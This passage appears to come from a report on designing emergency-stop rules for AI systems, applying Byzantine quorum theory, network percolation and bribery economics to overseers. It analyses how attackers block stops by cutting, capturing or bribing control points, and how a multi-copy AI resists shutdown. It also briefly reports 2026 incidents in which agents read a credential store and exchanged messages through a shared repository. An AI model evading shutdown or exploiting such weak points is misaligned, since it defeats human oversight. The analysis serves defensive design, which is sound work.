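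The holders do not need to discuss anything or agree on an order of events. Under a threshold of three, the equipment at each data centre halts the model once it has three valid votes and forwards them to the other sites, which then halt too. A Byzantine holder can send a vote to one site and withhold it from another, but this only delays the second site until the forwarded copy arrives. Two groups of three need not share a member, because both order the same thing. Later votes cannot undo the stop. The scheme still relies on messages eventually arriving, and an attacker who can permanently cut off a data centre can keep a model running there under any stop rule.

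Within the range, a lower threshold makes a stop harder to block, and a higher one makes it harder to force. If a stop takes *k* votes, up to *n* − *k* holders can refuse to vote without blocking it, and up to *k* − 1 can conspire without forcing one. The table gives these numbers for seven holders. The last two columns assume that two holders always vote the wrong way and that the five honest ones each independently miss an emergency 10 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 2 percent of the time, as in the previous section.

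| Votes needed to stop | Can refuse without blocking a stop | Can conspire without forcing a stop | Missed stop | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.0086 | 0.096 |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.081 | 0.0038 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.00008 |

The standard Byzantine quorum for seven holders is five votes, which would be a poor choice for an emergency stop. If two holders refuse to vote, all five honest holders must recognise the emergency, and at least one fails to do so 41 percent of the time. By the loss formula in the previous section, four votes are best if *r*, the weight of a wrongful stop relative to a missed one, is between about 0.8 and 87, and three are best if *r* is lower.

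Zanolini also allows for monitors that an attacker can fool in one direction only. Let *b* be the number of holders who are corrupt, *a* the number of others whom an attacker could trick into raising a false alarm, and *r* (here a headcount) the number whom it could persuade not to raise a true one. The group then needs *n* ≥ *a* + *r* + 2*b* + 1. Seven holders can tolerate one who is corrupt, one who can be tricked into a false alarm and three who can be persuaded not to raise a true one, but only if the threshold is exactly three.

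A stop rule of this kind also loses only some of its guarantees when too many holders fail. Li and Mazières note that traditional Byzantine protocols guarantee nothing once more than *f* members fail, and they built a variant of PBFT that limits the damage for up to 2*f* failures. If a third holder is Byzantine under a three-of-seven stop rule, the three can force wrongful stops whenever they like, but they still cannot prevent a justified one, because four honest holders remain.

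One vote is enough, whether or not the holder is honest, when the holder can produce evidence that anybody can verify. An example is a record, signed by the data centre, showing that a training run has exceeded its permitted size. Zanolini calls such a check self-verifying. Only one honest holder needs to find the evidence and send it.

### Restarts and changes of membership need more

A restart can be partial or conditional, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were in 2026. If three signatures were enough, three holders could order a model restarted with its old safeguards while three others ordered it restarted only with new ones. Some data centres would then run one version and some the other. A quorum of five makes this impossible but requires seven holders.

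Stop orders become harder to coordinate when they include other instructions. If data centres receive "stop model A and move its work to model B" and "stop model B and move its work to model A" in different sequences, they might end up running both models or neither. Such orders need a full agreement protocol, so an emergency order should contain only the instruction to stop.

The equipment at the data centre must also reject orders that later ones have replaced. Suppose the holders approve a restart, stop the system again a week later, and then someone presents the old restart order, which still has valid signatures. Timestamps help the equipment reject it only if at least one honest party has the latest order and responds to the equipment's query. For signed records, Malkhi and Reiter derive a quorum of (*n* + *f* + 1)/2 members, rounded up, which is five when *n* = 7 and *f* = 2. Without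 signatures, the group must have more than 4*f* members, so tolerating two Byzantine members requires at least nine in total.

Changes to the list of holders deserve at least as much protection. If one data centre accepts a new list while another still uses the old one, an order that is valid at one site may be invalid at the other. An attacker who got a false list accepted at any site could fill it with their own people, and the threshold for stopping would no longer protect that site. The next table sets out the requirements.

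| Decision | Holders needed to survive *f* Byzantine ones | Votes needed with seven holders and *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on evidence that anyone can verify | *f* + 1 | 1 |
| Stop on facts that every honest holder can check | 2*f* + 1 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Restart, choose between conflicting orders, or change the list of holders | 3*f* + 1 | 5 |

### When honest holders disagree

The lower requirement for stopping assumes that honest holders given the same facts will reach the same answer. They would probably agree on whether an agent had connected to a forbidden address, but they might disagree on whether it was trying to escape. OpenAI's on-call staff made a judgement of this second kind when they let the test continue on 27 June 2026, and other honest people with the same information might have stopped it.

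Suppose two of the five honest holders want to stop a system and three do not. Under a three-of-seven rule, either of the two Byzantine holders can cause a stop by voting for it, and together they can prevent one by withholding their votes. Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". This is hard to accept for an AI system that may be breaking out of its test environment, because honest people can be evenly divided about a danger that turns out to be real.

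The problem is worse if the data centres also act on votes to continue, because seven holders can supply three signatures for stopping and three for continuing, and each site would follow whichever set arrived first. Zanolini therefore applies the stricter requirement, *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, to questions of judgement. Counting only the votes to stop avoids the contradiction but lets three holders overrule four.

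Holders can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on the conditions for a stop. Under a rule such as "Stop if any agent reaches the internet without permission", each holder can check a fact instead of judging intentions. The conditions will not cover everything, since nobody can list every warning sign of an accident that has never happened. A system may also keep running only because too few votes to stop it arrived, so its continued operation does not prove that the holders consider it safe.

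### Listing who might fail together

The number *f* does not distinguish between holders. Castro and Liskov assumed that computers fail independently, and they advised giving each one different software, a different root password and a different administrator to make this true. Malkhi and Reiter replaced the number with a list of *fail-prone sets*, which are groups that might fail together, such as servers in the same place or under the same administration. The design has to survive the failure of any one set. This is possible for a plain stop on facts that all holders can check, as long as no two sets together include every holder. If a decision needs full agreement, even three sets together must not include every holder.

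Suppose four of the seven holders work for the company that built the AI system and three work for a government agency. Any threshold from three to five tolerates two corrupt holders, but none fully protects against an employer that can tell its staff how to vote. A threshold of three lets the agency stop the system alone, and a threshold of four lets the company do it. A threshold of five prevents both, but then either employer can block a stop.

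No other voting rule would help. When the company's four holders report an emergency and the agency's three deny it, the votes look the same whichever employer is corrupt, so the seven holders provide no more protection than two would.

If one of the agency's three holders moves to a university, the company has four holders, the agency two and the university one. A simple vote threshold still fails, because it must be at least five to keep the company from acting alone, and only three holders remain if the company's staff refuse to vote. Requiring votes from at least two different employers works, because the company cannot stop the system by itself, and the agency and the university can stop it without the company. A restart that has to survive one corrupt employer would need a fourth employer, because with only three, the three sets of holders that could be corrupt would together include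 everybody.

In this example, a designer could get the same result by giving the university's vote more weight. When holders share more than one thing, weights may not be enough. Zanolini's example of nine AI monitors can be adapted to nine holders, one for each combination of three employers and three suppliers of monitoring software. An attacker that controls one employer and one supplier controls or deceives five of the nine. Requiring five votes or fewer lets the attacker force a stop, and requiring five or more lets it block one. Zanolini proved that no system of weights prevents both. A rule that works is to require, for every choice of one employer and one supplier, at least one voter who depends on neither. This keeps the attacker from forcing a stop, and it can't block one because the four holders beyond its reach always meet the requirement.

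It also helps to keep separate lists for the two kinds of mistake, missing a needed stop and making a wrongful one. Suppose three monitors can vote to stop an AI agent: two language models and a simple program that compares log entries. A single message from the agent may convince both models that nothing is wrong, so the program's vote would have to be enough by itself. But then anyone who forged the program's log could force a wrongful stop. Zanolini shows that no rule for these three monitors avoids both problems. If a second program that reads an independent log replaces one of the language models, any two votes can be enough to stop the agent. This avoids both problems, at least against an attacker who can either send one persuasive message or forge one log, but not both.

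These rules protect only against the combinations of failures on the list. An unknown supplier shared by two supposedly independent monitoring tools would defeat the nine-holder scheme. Malkhi and Reiter also observe that revealing the list shows an attacker which combinations of failures the design cannot survive. Their method for hiding the list from the system's users requires at least 5*f* members, or ten for *f* = 2.

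### Voting on an output and voting to stop

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using these methods inside AI systems. Several AI modules would receive the same task, and a protocol such as PBFT would select an output that a quorum of them supports. Surviving one faulty module takes four, and therefore about four times as much computation. The modules should differ in design, training data and preferably supplier, so that they do not all make the same mistake. The Space Shuttle had a similar arrangement, with four computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup.

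One example is a self-driving car with five modules. Four conclude that an object on the road is a harmless plastic bag, but the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. If one module overlooks an obstacle and the others vote to stop, the car stops.

Quorum theory partly supports ignoring the lone vote. If a single vote were enough to brake, one Byzantine module could halt the car at any time. With five modules and *f* = 1, a stop should take between two and four votes. But the theory assumes that honest modules agree on the facts. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting makes a computer system reliable only if all the working processors use the same input. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that the car's modules might use different sensors, some cameras and others radar. In fog, a radar module may be the only one that detects a pedestrian, and the other four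 would outvote it even though it was working correctly.

Their example also assumes the object is a bag, which the car cannot know. Suppose a lone vote to brake is right one time in a hundred. Driving on is the correct choice 99 times out of 100, but braking is still better if hitting a person is more than 99 times as bad as braking for a bag. Majority voting works well when the possible mistakes are about equally harmful, as they may be when choosing between two answers to a routine question. An emergency stop is valuable mainly because wrongly continuing can do far more harm than wrongly stopping.

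deVadoss and Artzt recognise part of this problem. They write that a strict majority may miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and they mention two-out-of-three voting as a compromise. They also describe the refusal to act without a quorum as a "conservative approach to safety". It is conservative when doing nothing is harmless. A moving car or a running AI agent carries on when its overseers fail to agree, so the cautious version would require a quorum for continuing. If four of the five modules had to approve each decision to drive on, two votes to brake would stop the car.

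For five modules and one fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting after a quorum of "at least 3 (or 4)" modules approves. Three is too few when the modules must choose between conflicting outputs, because two groups of three may share only one module, and it may be the faulty one. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language models can fail to agree even when there are enough of them to satisfy *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. deVadoss and Artzt also acknowledge that if all the modules learned the same flawed objective, they may agree on a dangerous action.

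A single vote can trigger a smaller response even if it can't shut the system down. If one of a car's modules votes to stop, the car can slow down while the modules repeat their checks. If seven people hold stop votes over an AI system, one vote might pause a test for an hour, and the test would resume unless two more holders voted to stop it. A corrupt holder could call one pause after another, so the rules would have to limit how often each holder can do it.

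## What percolation theory says about attacks on a network of control points

The voting rules in the previous section work only if a holder's vote reaches the equipment that carries it out. The vote may pass through an alarm desk, a mail server, a login system and a data-centre operator on the way. An attacker who can't corrupt the holders can try to cut them off from one another. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, deals with how many points a network can lose before the rest lose contact.

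The *nodes* of the network are the control points, and the links are the channels that carry alarms and orders. Two nodes belong to the same component if a message can get from one to the other, directly or through other nodes. A large working network has a *giant component*, one that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. The *percolation threshold* is the share of nodes whose loss makes the giant component disappear, leaving only small disconnected pieces. Past this threshold, a monitor in one piece cannot alert a holder in another, even if both work perfectly.

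### Where the threshold lies

In the simplest model, a homogeneous random network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. Let *c* be the mean degree, the average number of links per node. A node that receives an alarm through one link has, on average, *c* other links for passing it on, because in this model having one link does not change the chance of having others. The alarm spreads through a giant component if *c* is above one, since each relay then reaches more than one new node on average, and dies out after a few steps if *c* is below one.

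If a share *x* of the nodes fails at random, each surviving node loses the same share of its neighbours on average, so the mean degree falls from *c* to *c*(1 − *x*). The giant component disappears when the mean degree reaches one, at *x* = 1 − 1/*c*. With an average of two links per node, half the nodes have to fail, and with four links, 75 percent. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) gives a more general formula that also covers networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of links.

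A network can become unreliable long before it reaches the threshold. The share *g* of surviving nodes that belong to the giant component satisfies *g* = 1 − e^(−*c*(1 − *x*)*g*), because a surviving node is outside the component only if none of its links lead to a node inside. With *c* = 4, *g* is 98 percent at the start, 80 percent after half the nodes have failed, and 31 percent after 70 percent have. When half the nodes have failed, there is about a 16 percent chance that a particular monitor and a particular switch have both survived and can still reach each other.

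### Random failures and chosen targets

In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a few *hubs* have a great many. Physicists call a network *scale-free* if the share of nodes with *k* links falls roughly as a power of *k*, which is slow enough for very large hubs to exist.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated a homogeneous network and a scale-free one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or in order from the best-connected down, to imitate an informed attack. In the scale-free network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path between the remaining nodes, since random removal rarely hits a hub. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled the path length, and removing about 18 percent this way broke the network into small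 pieces. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke apart when they removed the best-connected 3 percent.

The preprint of this paper put the homogeneous network's threshold under random failure at 28 percent, but the formula gives 75 percent. *Nature*, which had published the paper, issued an *Erratum* in 2001. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), uses the formula and so implies 75 percent. It also says that targeted attacks break a homogeneous network sooner than random failures do, whereas the preprint had found no substantial difference. A formula in Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume's *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (2009) gives a threshold of about 36 percent for a targeted attack on a homogeneous network with an average of four links per node. Such a network is therefore also weaker against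 an informed attacker than against random failure, because some of its nodes have eight or nine links by chance. It can still lose about twice as large a share of its nodes to a targeted attack as the scale-free network can before it breaks up.

Barabási's textbook *Network Science* gives estimates for several real networks.

| Network | Share lost at random before it breaks apart | Share of best-connected nodes lost before it breaks apart |
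|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 92% | 16% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Email | 92% | 4% |

The email network is probably the closest match to a workforce passing on an alarm. It could lose a random 90% of its people and still have a giant component, but an attacker who silenced the busiest 4% would break it up.

### Disputed figures

Cohen and colleagues calculated that the Internet would keep a giant component until more than 99 percent of its nodes had failed at random. Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005), in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, objected that this does not hold for finite networks in which many nodes have only one link. In their simulations of Internet-like networks with about a million nodes, the giant component disappeared when about 90 percent of the nodes had failed. When half had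 failed, it already contained only about a quarter of the surviving nodes.

Hubs did help, but the 99 percent figure exaggerates how much. These networks had only about two links per node, and according to Magnien and colleagues, a homogeneous network with equally few links falls apart after losing 47 percent of its nodes.

The estimates for targeted attacks were too optimistic as well. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001), in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, confirmed by calculation that scale-free networks break after losing a small share of their hubs. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in a *Comment* on that paper, replied that it "seriously overestimates" how much damage such networks can withstand. Cohen and colleagues had treated the number of links per node as continuous rather than whole, which gave them the wrong number of nodes with a single link. For an Internet-like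 network, Magnien and colleagues calculate an attack threshold of 5.6 percent with the continuous approximation and 1.8 percent with whole numbers.

This correction does not affect another point in the 2001 paper, that, close to the threshold, the average distance between connected nodes grows with the square root of their number instead of with its logarithm. For 10,000 nodes, this means on the order of 100 steps instead of about seven. An alarm that has to pass through 100 people may arrive too late to be useful, and any corrupt person among them can suppress it.

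Magnien and colleagues concluded that the contrast between random failure and attack is "much less striking than generally thought". One of their experiments suggests that keeping a network's layout secret gives limited protection, because even a little knowledge of it helps an attacker. When they removed nodes at random but skipped the dead ends, the threshold in a simulated scale-free network of 100,000 nodes fell from 74 percent to 29 percent.

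In *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, Li, Alderson, Doyle and colleagues (2005) questioned whether hubs hold the real Internet together. A node can have many links without being essential to other nodes' connections. Magnien and colleagues summarise the engineers' account, in which the machines with the most links sit at the edge of the Internet and the network depends more on core machines with fewer links. An attacker who counted links would therefore choose poor targets, and an auditor who used the same method would protect the wrong control points. For example, the only engineer who can log in to the shutdown switch may have a single line on the organisation chart.

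### Networks that depend on each other

Besides messages, an office that monitors an AI system needs electricity, a cloud provider and an identity system that lets its staff log in, and other overseers may depend on the same services. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a model by Buldyrev and colleagues in which two networks depend on each other in this way. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only while its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

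Suppose monitoring offices form one network and login servers the other. Each office needs its server, and each server needs that office's staff to run it. If some offices fail, their servers fail too. This cuts other servers off from the rest of their network, which disables more offices, and so on until the failures stop or nothing is left.

Let *s* be the share of nodes that survive the first failure and *G* the share of all nodes that still work at the end. For a single network with mean degree *c*, *G* = *s*(1 − e^(−*cG*)), since a working node must survive the first failure and have at least one link into the working component. For two coupled networks, each with mean degree *c*, *G* = *s*(1 − e^(−*cG*))², since the node and its partner both need such a link.

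The square changes how the network fails. When *G* is small, the expression in brackets is roughly *cG*. In a single network, a small working component can therefore persist as long as *sc* is above one, and *G* shrinks gradually to zero as more nodes fail. In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is roughly *sc*²*G*², which is less than *G* once *G* is small enough. A small component therefore can't persist, so *G* drops to zero all at once.

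Two coupled homogeneous networks collapse unless at least 2.4554/*c* of the nodes survive the initial failures, where *c* is the average number of links per node. The threshold for a single network is 1/*c*. With an average of four links per node, the pair collapses after about 39 percent of the nodes fail at random, compared with 75 percent for a single network. Just before the collapse, 31 percent of the nodes still work together, so an operator watching only the size of the working network would get little warning. A single network with the same initial losses would still have 54 percent of its nodes connected. Coupling also removes the advantage of hubs under random failure, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

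Havlin and colleagues attribute the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 to this kind of coupling between power stations and the communication servers that controlled them. When they ran the model on a map of the two Italian networks, one failed power station switched off four servers and cut off three more, and the cascade eventually blacked out more than half the system. The simulation doesn't prove that the real blackout followed the same course.

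A blackout in North America the month before is closer to the problem of AI oversight because it began with a failed monitor. According to *Network Science*, a software bug silenced the alarm system in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not know they had to redirect power after an overloaded line hit a tree. A manageable local fault then spread and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

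Direct tests of the theory are scarce because nobody can switch off parts of a national grid as an experiment. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes a laboratory version made of two superconducting networks that exchange heat. As the temperature rose, each network lost its superconductivity gradually when separate, but the two lost it abruptly and together when coupled. This result supports the mathematics but gives little information about how strongly real offices and cloud services depend on one another.

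The same paper describes a danger for networks whose nodes depend on partners a moderate distance away. Under some conditions, destroying everything inside a small circle starts a collapse that spreads outward through the entire network. The circle has to exceed a critical size, but that size doesn't grow with the network, so making the network larger gives no protection.

### Keeping some overseers independent

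Backup supplies weaken the coupling. A server with its own emergency generator keeps running when the local power station fails, and with enough such servers the collapse becomes gradual again.

The formula for random failures shows how many nodes need to be independent. Suppose a share *q* of the monitoring offices relies on a shared login service and the rest have their own. If the service fails completely, the network loses the offices that rely on it but keeps a giant component as long as *q* is below 1 − 1/*c*. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) derives this condition for coupled networks in general. With four links per office, slightly more than a quarter of the offices would have to be independent for any giant component to survive. If half are independent, about 40 percent of all the offices can still reach one another after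 the service fails.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish between links that create a need and links that offer another route. If each node in the two coupled networks has an average of one extra channel to the other network, besides its four ordinary links, the collapse comes after a loss of 51 percent instead of 39. A second login system helps an overseer who can use either one, but does harm if the overseer has to pass through both.

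If all the overseers rely on one identity system with no backup, one failure disables everybody, so there is no threshold to calculate. This is the common-cause failure from the earlier probability calculations, and in a network it appears as a hidden hub. A store of credentials, such as the one OpenAI's agents could read in July 2026, can be the most important node in an oversight network without appearing on any list of people who may order a shutdown.

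### Laying out the connections

In a small example from *Network Science*, six links connect a hub to six outer nodes, and removing the hub isolates all of them. Adding six more links, for instance by joining the outer nodes in a ring, doubles the cost of the network but keeps the outer nodes connected if the hub is removed. To split them, an attacker has to remove the hub and two outer nodes.

The textbook also reports that, for a given number of links, the large network that best withstands both random failures and attacks has a single hub. All the other nodes have the same number of links, ideally enough to keep them connected if the hub is removed. An AI oversight scheme could follow this pattern with a central coordinator who can reach everybody quickly, as long as monitors, holders and data centres can also reach one another without the coordinator. This would give the scheme some of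 the speed of central authority, and an attacker could not prevent a stop by silencing the coordinator.

Alternative routes help only if they have no relay in common, so two telephone companies that lease the same cable provide only one route. If up to *f* relays may be corrupt, a signed stop order needs *f* + 1 separate routes, because a corrupt relay can discard the order but cannot forge a different one. An unsigned order needs 2*f* + 1, so that true copies outnumber false ones. For two corrupt relays, that means three routes for a signed order and five for an unsigned one.

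A designer can look for the hidden hubs, which counting links will not reveal, by listing everything each control point requires to receive an alarm, log in and act, including suppliers and shared passwords. The designer can then delete each item in turn and check which holders can still reach the switch. Turning the item off in a drill is a better test, since staff often don't know what their tools depend on.

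### Small groups and dishonest nodes

The thresholds describe large networks, so they mean little for a council of seven. Seven holders can fail in only 128 combinations, and a designer can check every one. If each holder has a direct channel to every other, any two survivors can still talk, so the council will have too few votes to act long before it has too few connections. Percolation theory is more useful for the wider network around the council, which may include thousands of monitors, on-call staff and machines.

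The theory also assumes that a failed node is removed from the network. A captured control point keeps all its links and can keep answering routine checks while it withholds alarms or sends false reassurances. Even a network in which every node was captured would still count as fully connected. The thresholds therefore overstate the network's resilience if the attacker takes nodes over instead of switching them off.

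Connectivity still matters in that case, because it determines whether the honest holders can keep working together after cutting off a node they suspect. They can do this in a flatter network, but in a hub-and-spoke network, isolating a suspect hub breaks up the network just as an attack that removed the hub would.

### When the system to be stopped is also a network

An AI system that runs as many communicating copies is also a network, so the robustness that helps overseers helps it too. Officials who shut down copies as they happen to find them are removing nodes at random. If each copy exchanges messages with four others on average, the officials have to stop 75 percent of the copies before the rest lose contact. Havlin and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why computer viruses persist for so long on the Internet despite widespread anti-virus software.

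Officials can do better by targeting the hubs, as doctors can by vaccinating the people with the most acquaintances. The software repository through which OpenAI's agents traded messages in 2026 was a hub. But officials have a harder task than someone attacking an oversight network, because breaking up the network isn't enough. A monitor cut off from the holders is useless, whereas an isolated copy of an AI system keeps running and may find another way to communicate.

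Dependencies are more useful to the overseers. Under a renewal rule, each copy needs regular permission to run, so cutting a copy off also stops it. Copies also depend on electricity, but that is hard to cut in practice. A renewal rule has no effect on a stolen copy whose new owner has removed the check.

Overseers should avoid depending on any infrastructure they plan to switch off. If the monitors run in the same cloud region as the AI system, shutting down that region to stop the system would also disable the monitors that could confirm it had stopped. Any copies running elsewhere would then be harder to find.

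## What economic theory says about bribing, capturing and colluding overseers

A rule designed for *f* = 2 survives any two Byzantine holders, but an attacker who can afford to bribe a third may defeat it. Economists usually assume that people take a bribe if it leaves them better off, and then calculate what the attacker would have to pay.

### Bribing one inspector

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a three-level organisation. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports to the owner. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, and wants to pay the worker less when many are faulty.

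If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, honest reports are cheap to get. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report says, so the engineer has nothing to gain by lying. But if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, both gain when the worker pays for a good report, because a bad one would cost the worker money and leave the engineer's wage unchanged. The owner then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer.

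An AI developer whose model is under evaluation is in the worker's position. Suppose a bad report would cost the developer $50 million. An evaluator paid a fixed fee could still sell the developer a good report. A reward for finding faults would have to exceed $50 million to beat the largest bribe the developer would pay, and a reward that large would give the evaluator a strong reason to invent faults.

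A bribe need not be money. Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take other forms, and cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers against management. An AI evaluator might hope for a job at the developer or for continued access to its models, which is one reason people dispute how independent such evaluators are. Tirole also argued that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, and that this helps explain why governments move civil servants around. Rotating evaluators would also make collusion harder, but each new one would know less about the system.

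The engineer is useless in this example only because the owner never sees any other evidence of quality. If customers return faulty parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to the returns. An AI evaluator could likewise post a bond and lose it if the system later caused harm. This would work for frequent, modest harms, but no evaluator could post a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe.

A supervisor can also take money to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal (the owner, in the example) can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Automatic logging probably meets that condition, but a manual evaluation that takes months may not.

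### Splitting the inspector's job

Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting a regulator's tasks and information among several regulators can make collusion easier to prevent, even if all of them would take bribes.

Suppose an AI model has one behavioural fault and one security fault. The developer earns $12 million if neither is revealed, $2 million if one is, and nothing if both are. A single inspector who finds both can demand up to $12 million to hide them. Suppose instead that two inspectors each find one fault, and neither knows what the other has found or will report. Hiding the security fault is worth $10 million to the developer if the other fault stays hidden, but only $2 million if the other fault is revealed. An inspector who wants to be sure the developer will accept can therefore ask for at most $2 million. The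 government can outbid both bribes by offering each inspector slightly more than $2 million, whereas it would have to offer a single inspector more than $12 million.

This result depends on the inspectors' caution. Laffont and Martimort's proof requires "safe side-contracting offers", which the regulated firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. An inspector willing to risk a refusal might ask for $10 million and get it. The saving also disappears if the inspectors share what they know and bargain together, since they then act as a single inspector. It also disappears if each fault costs the developer $6 million whether or not the other comes out, because two safe bribes then add up to the full $12 million.

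Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that splitting oversight between two regulators reduces the profit a firm makes from its private information but also makes the allocation of resources less efficient.

### Buying a majority for three dollars

Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2004; final version 2007) that dividing a decision among voters can make bribery much cheaper. His example is a builder who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours, but it applies equally well to an AI system. Suppose three holders decide by majority whether to restart a system that all three consider dangerous. Each would pay $1 million to prevent the restart. An attacker offers each holder $1 for a yes vote, plus $1 million if that vote is *pivotal*, meaning that the system would have stayed off without it.

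| How the other two vote | This holder's payoff from voting no | This holder's payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $1 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | $1 |
| Both yes | −$1,000,000 | −$999,999 |

When the other two split, a yes vote restarts the system, but the attacker's $1 million makes up for the harm. In the other two rows, this holder's vote doesn't affect the outcome. Voting yes is therefore $1 better in every case, so all three vote yes. The restart would then have gone ahead even if one of them had voted no, so no vote is pivotal and the attacker pays only $3 in total. A sole holder with the same concerns would not have sold the decision for less than $1 million.

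Dal Bó proved that the scheme works on a committee of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity. It works even if the attacker gains very little from the decision or the holders don't know what the others have been promised. If the holders all agree to vote no, each still does better by voting yes unless they can enforce the agreement.

### Which thresholds are cheapest to buy

An attacker needs *k* of the *n* holders to force a stop and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. The attacker pays an ordinary bribe whether or not the holder's vote is pivotal, so it must compensate each of those holders in full. The pivotal scheme costs almost nothing if the attacker can recruit at least one more holder than it needs, and becomes expensive only when the attacker needs all of them. The table applies this to seven holders, each of whom wants $1 million to go along with either kind of mistake.

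| Votes needed to stop | Forcing a stop with ordinary bribes | Blocking a stop with ordinary bribes | Forcing a stop with pivotal bribes | Blocking a stop with pivotal bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | $1m | $7m | A few dollars | $7m |
| 3 of 7 | $3m | $5m | A few dollars | A few dollars |
| 4 of 7 | $4m | $4m | A few dollars | A few dollars |
| 5 of 7 | $5m | $3m | A few dollars | A few dollars |
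| 7 of 7 | $7m | $1m | $7m | A few dollars |

Against ordinary bribes, the trade-off is the same as in quorum theory. Pivotal bribes weaken the case for intermediate thresholds, because those are the only thresholds that an attacker who offers them can manipulate cheaply in both directions.

A few holders who never take bribes change this considerably. Suppose three of the seven are incorruptible and judge correctly. Under a four-of-seven rule, an attacker needs all four of the others to force a wrongful stop or to block a justified one. Each of the four is then pivotal, so the price is $4 million either way. A threshold of three makes blocking impossible but forcing cheap again, since the attacker needs only three of the four. A threshold of five makes forcing impossible but blocking cheap, for the same reason. Dal Bó makes a similar point about legislatures, where a supermajority rule is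 enough to end costless capture if some members are honest.

### Making votes harder to buy

The attacker can tell who was pivotal only by knowing how everybody voted, which signed votes that anyone can check would reveal. If votes are secret, the attacker can pay only according to the result. Dal Bó found that this raises the price of a three-member majority from $3 to about $2 million, the same as the cost of ordinary bribes for individual votes.

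That figure assumes the attacker wants a yes vote to be each bribed member's best choice whatever the others do. An attacker who relies on how members expect one another to vote can pay less. *Buying voters* (2024) considers three members whose losses are private. Suppose each loss is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, and the attacker offers all three the same bribe. A member accepts if the bribe exceeds their loss times the chance that their vote decides the outcome.

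If members with losses below a cutoff *v* (in millions) accept, the chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2*v*(1 − *v*). The cutoff therefore satisfies *b* = 2*v*²(1 − *v*), where *b* is the bribe to each member, also in millions. The right-hand side is never more than 8/27, so with any larger bribe the only equilibrium is that everybody accepts, because nobody expects to be pivotal. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, which analyses the same example, says a total of 8/9 is enough to bribe all three members, or about $889,000 here. To be certain that a sole holder accepts, the attacker might have to pay the full $1 million.

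Personal liability raises the price in a different way. Suppose a holder who votes for a bad restart loses an amount *c*, perhaps through dismissal or a fine, even if the vote was not pivotal. The attacker can pay all three holders *c* and promise the extra $1 million only for a pivotal vote, or pay two holders $1 million + *c* each. Dal Bó showed that the price is whichever total is lower:

Price = min{3*c*, 2($1m + *c*)}

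With a penalty of $200,000, the attacker pays $600,000, half what a sole holder facing the same penalty would cost. The committee costs more than a sole holder only when the penalty exceeds $500,000, so modest fines would not make three holders safer from this attack than one.

Secrecy and personal liability are hard to combine. After a bad restart under a secret ballot, the public knows that at least two of the three holders voted for it, but not which ones. It can replace all three, but it cannot remove the guilty and keep an honest one. If every holder expects to lose $200,000 by being replaced, the attacker has to pay $2.4 million, four times the price under public voting. Once the penalty exceeds $2 million, however, capture costs the same under either system, and public votes have the advantage of identifying the guilty.

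Dal Bó concluded that votes should stay secret unless personal accountability is strong and the people enforcing it can tell a good vote from a bad one. The second condition is hard to meet for AI shutdown. An outsider who can't judge whether a stop was justified may punish the holders who got it right. Accountability also weakens if the attacker rewards the people who are supposed to impose it. In Dal Bó's example, a government funds projects in legislators' districts so that voters forgive the legislators. A developer could similarly promise research funding to the universities that employ the holders.

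A secret ballot gives no protection against bribery if the attacker can see the votes. An intruder in the counting software could offer bribes that depend on whether a vote was decisive, while the public, unable to see the votes, could not punish anyone for how they voted. Dal Bó notes that public votes are better in this case.

Holders could also protect themselves with a contract that makes everyone who votes to restart a dangerous system pay those who vote against. An attacker would then have to cover these payments as well as the bribes. The holders need enough money to make the threat of payment credible, and someone has to enforce the contract.

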